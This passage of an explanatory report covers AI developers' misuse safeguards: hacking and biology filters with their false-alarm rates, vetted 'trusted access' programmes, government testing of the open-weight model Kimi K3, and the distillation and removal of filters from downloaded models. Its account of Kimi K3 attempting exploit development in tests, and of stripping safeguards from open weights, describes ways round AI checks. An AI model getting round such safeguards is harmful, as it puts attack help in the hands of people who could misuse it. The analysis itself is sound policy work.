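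The company's next step suggests that defenders' needs mattered more than the model's weakness at exploitation. Mythos 5.1 was the strongest hacking model Anthropic had released, and Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the public can use it to find software flaws but not to develop exploits. Users of the programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous filter. If Anthropic allowed discovery only on models that were weak at exploitation, it would have kept discovery blocked on this one.

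Mowshowitz notes that the line between source code and compiled programs has the side effect of favouring companies that publish only compiled programs. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source project, so an attacker can use Opus 5 to search it for flaws just as its maintainers can. The maintainers gain an advantage only if they search first and have time to fix what they find. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that find and patch flaws in open-source software. This should help, though the credits don't pay for the people who have to check and install the fixes.

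### Filters for biology

In biology, Anthropic started with an even broader filter, which blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched, including those from students, doctors and patients trying to understand a lab result. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The broad filter let people use Fable 5 for everything else in the meantime.

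For the August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier treats as harmful, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The 85% forecast for Opus 5's hacking filter is a separate figure that compares two models, while the biology figure compares one model before and after an update. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how often the new filter still flags harmless questions. If the old filter had flagged 10% of harmless biology questions, the new one would still flag 1.5%.

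The update mostly helped people with everyday questions. It helped professional scientists much less, because Fable 5 still reroutes dual-use research, including molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic's separate offer of support for scientists limits biology and chemistry researchers to the Opus models for the same reason.

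Public complaints about the rerouting seem to have come mainly from outside biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send some biology and chemistry questions to an older model. The backlash doesn't show how much laboratory research the policy delayed.

Biology is hard to filter because harmless research can look dangerous even to an expert. Captopril, for example, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom. The hacking filter can use whether the user has the source code as a rough sign of intent. Biology has no equally simple sign, so the biology filter blocks whole subjects.

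Rerouting may also protect less in biology than in hacking. Opus 5 answers the biology questions that Fable 5's filter blocks, and it did about as well as Mythos 5 on short biology tests. So on short questions, honest scientists and attackers both get nearly as much help as they would without the reroute, unless Opus 5's own biology filter blocks the question. Rerouting should make more difference on long research projects, where Opus 5 was clearly weaker and where Anthropic expects the most serious danger.

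The same filters cover chemistry, but Anthropic's announcements give no separate figures for it, so outsiders can't tell how often the filters block harmless chemical work.

### Trusted access

A classifier usually can't determine from a request who sent it or whether the sender has permission, because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Trusted access addresses this by relaxing the restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

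OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added stricter tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. Individual applicants need a paid account and a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations apply separately.

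OpenAI sets stricter access requirements for its stronger models. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from two of the GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, needs separate approval and must connect from a network address OpenAI has listed. Even then, some filters stay on, and users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

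Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program removes some blocks for approved defenders, and businesses can apply to use it for penetration testing. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers scientists a filter designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1 for biologists, and at first offered that model only to American organisations. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use the company's newest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

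Defenders can also benefit from a strong model without direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes. The customer gets much of the defensive benefit, and a product that does one job is harder to misuse than a general-purpose model.

The main argument for trusted access is that keeping the public's filter on for vetted security professionals would disrupt a lot of legitimate work and catch almost nobody. In the earlier example, one request in 100,000 was harmful. If vetting made harmful requests 100 times rarer, a filter that flagged 1% of harmless requests would be right only about once in 105,000 flags. For security professionals, the filter would flag far more than 1% of harmless requests, because so much of their ordinary work resembles an attack.

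Each approved account is more dangerous if a criminal steals it or an insider misuses it, so OpenAI requires physical keys. Checking someone's identity also doesn't establish what they intend to do.

Other objections concern who gets left out. Daybreak isn't available in every region. If OpenAI turns an applicant down, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also had to remove some individual Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process, and those users must reapply with no guarantee of approval. An independent researcher or a small hospital is less able than a bank to cope with such problems.

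Programmes that grant exemptions mostly help organisations that enrolled in advance, because one that first applies during an attack may get approval too late. Mowshowitz was surprised that Hugging Face apparently had no exemption when it needed AI help to investigate the attack on its systems.

Privacy concerns may also put some users off. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, but it is introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some testers withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of its data retention policy.

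Most of these objections are reasons to run the programmes better, with faster decisions, a proper appeals process and wider availability. The more fundamental objection is that a private company decides who counts as a legitimate defender. Governments could take over part of the vetting, as the US government has begun to do with biologists, but that could make access harder for people in other countries.

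### Models that anyone can download

Filters and access checks work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and train it further to refuse less often. Open-weight models therefore limit how much the safeguards of closed-model developers can achieve.

In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They compared it with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and with the best American closed models.

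| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench: gained full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks during the tests. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports, so others can now run the model on their own machines.

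The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the closed models with their filters turned off, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker than the table suggests.

The AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank in 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The published results give a rough minimum for the lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the test network The Last Ones, in early April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a little over three months later, but it did far worse than Mythos Preview on both that network and ExploitBench. The best open model in July still trailed the best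 closed model of April, so the lag was more than three months, though neither test shows how much more.

Open models also affect which abilities are worth blocking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, not far below the 40% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8, the model that replaced Fable 5 when its hacking filter was triggered, though the two set-ups may have differed. Blocking hacking help at that level would do little to stop an attacker who could download a model almost as good. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly reflect this, since they treat searching for flaws as high-risk only when other widely available models couldn't find the same flaws. As open models improve, fewer abilities will be worth blocking, starting with the least advanced.

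Closed developers try to preserve the lag by preventing distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says some groups use thousands of fake accounts to do this and can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Fable 5.1 has stronger protections against distillation, and identity checks may also help.

Even a short lag helps in software, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one, provided users install the fixes in time. A lag of a few months helps less in biology, because vaccines and treatments usually take much longer to prepare.

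### Filtering use or leaving the ability out

A developer could instead try to keep a hazardous ability out of the model. That would avoid most false alarms and leave less for someone who steals or downloads the model to misuse. But it would also deny the ability to defenders and legitimate scientists. The developer couldn't make exceptions for them, whereas it can exempt a hospital's security team from a filter in a day.

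A filter is also easier to correct than a decision about which text to remove before pretraining. Anthropic rewrote and retrained Fable 5's biology filter within several weeks. A developer that removed too much text before pretraining would have to train the model further or start again. If it removed too little, it might not find out until it tested the finished model.

Leaving cyber tasks out of training doesn't remove the need for a hacking filter. Opus 5 was trained without them and still improved so much at hacking that it needed a filter similar to Fable 5's. Leaving them out may still have helped, because the model is weaker at exploitation and can do less damage when the filter misses something.

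Biology is more promising, because filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can remove dangerous facts and leave other abilities intact. This approach is more useful for a company that publishes its weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave off a filter that runs separately from the model. It suits a company that sells to drug researchers less well, because its customers need some of the facts it would remove. Such a company could offer the public a model trained without the dangerous material and give vetted scientists a version that has it, but it would have to build and test two models.
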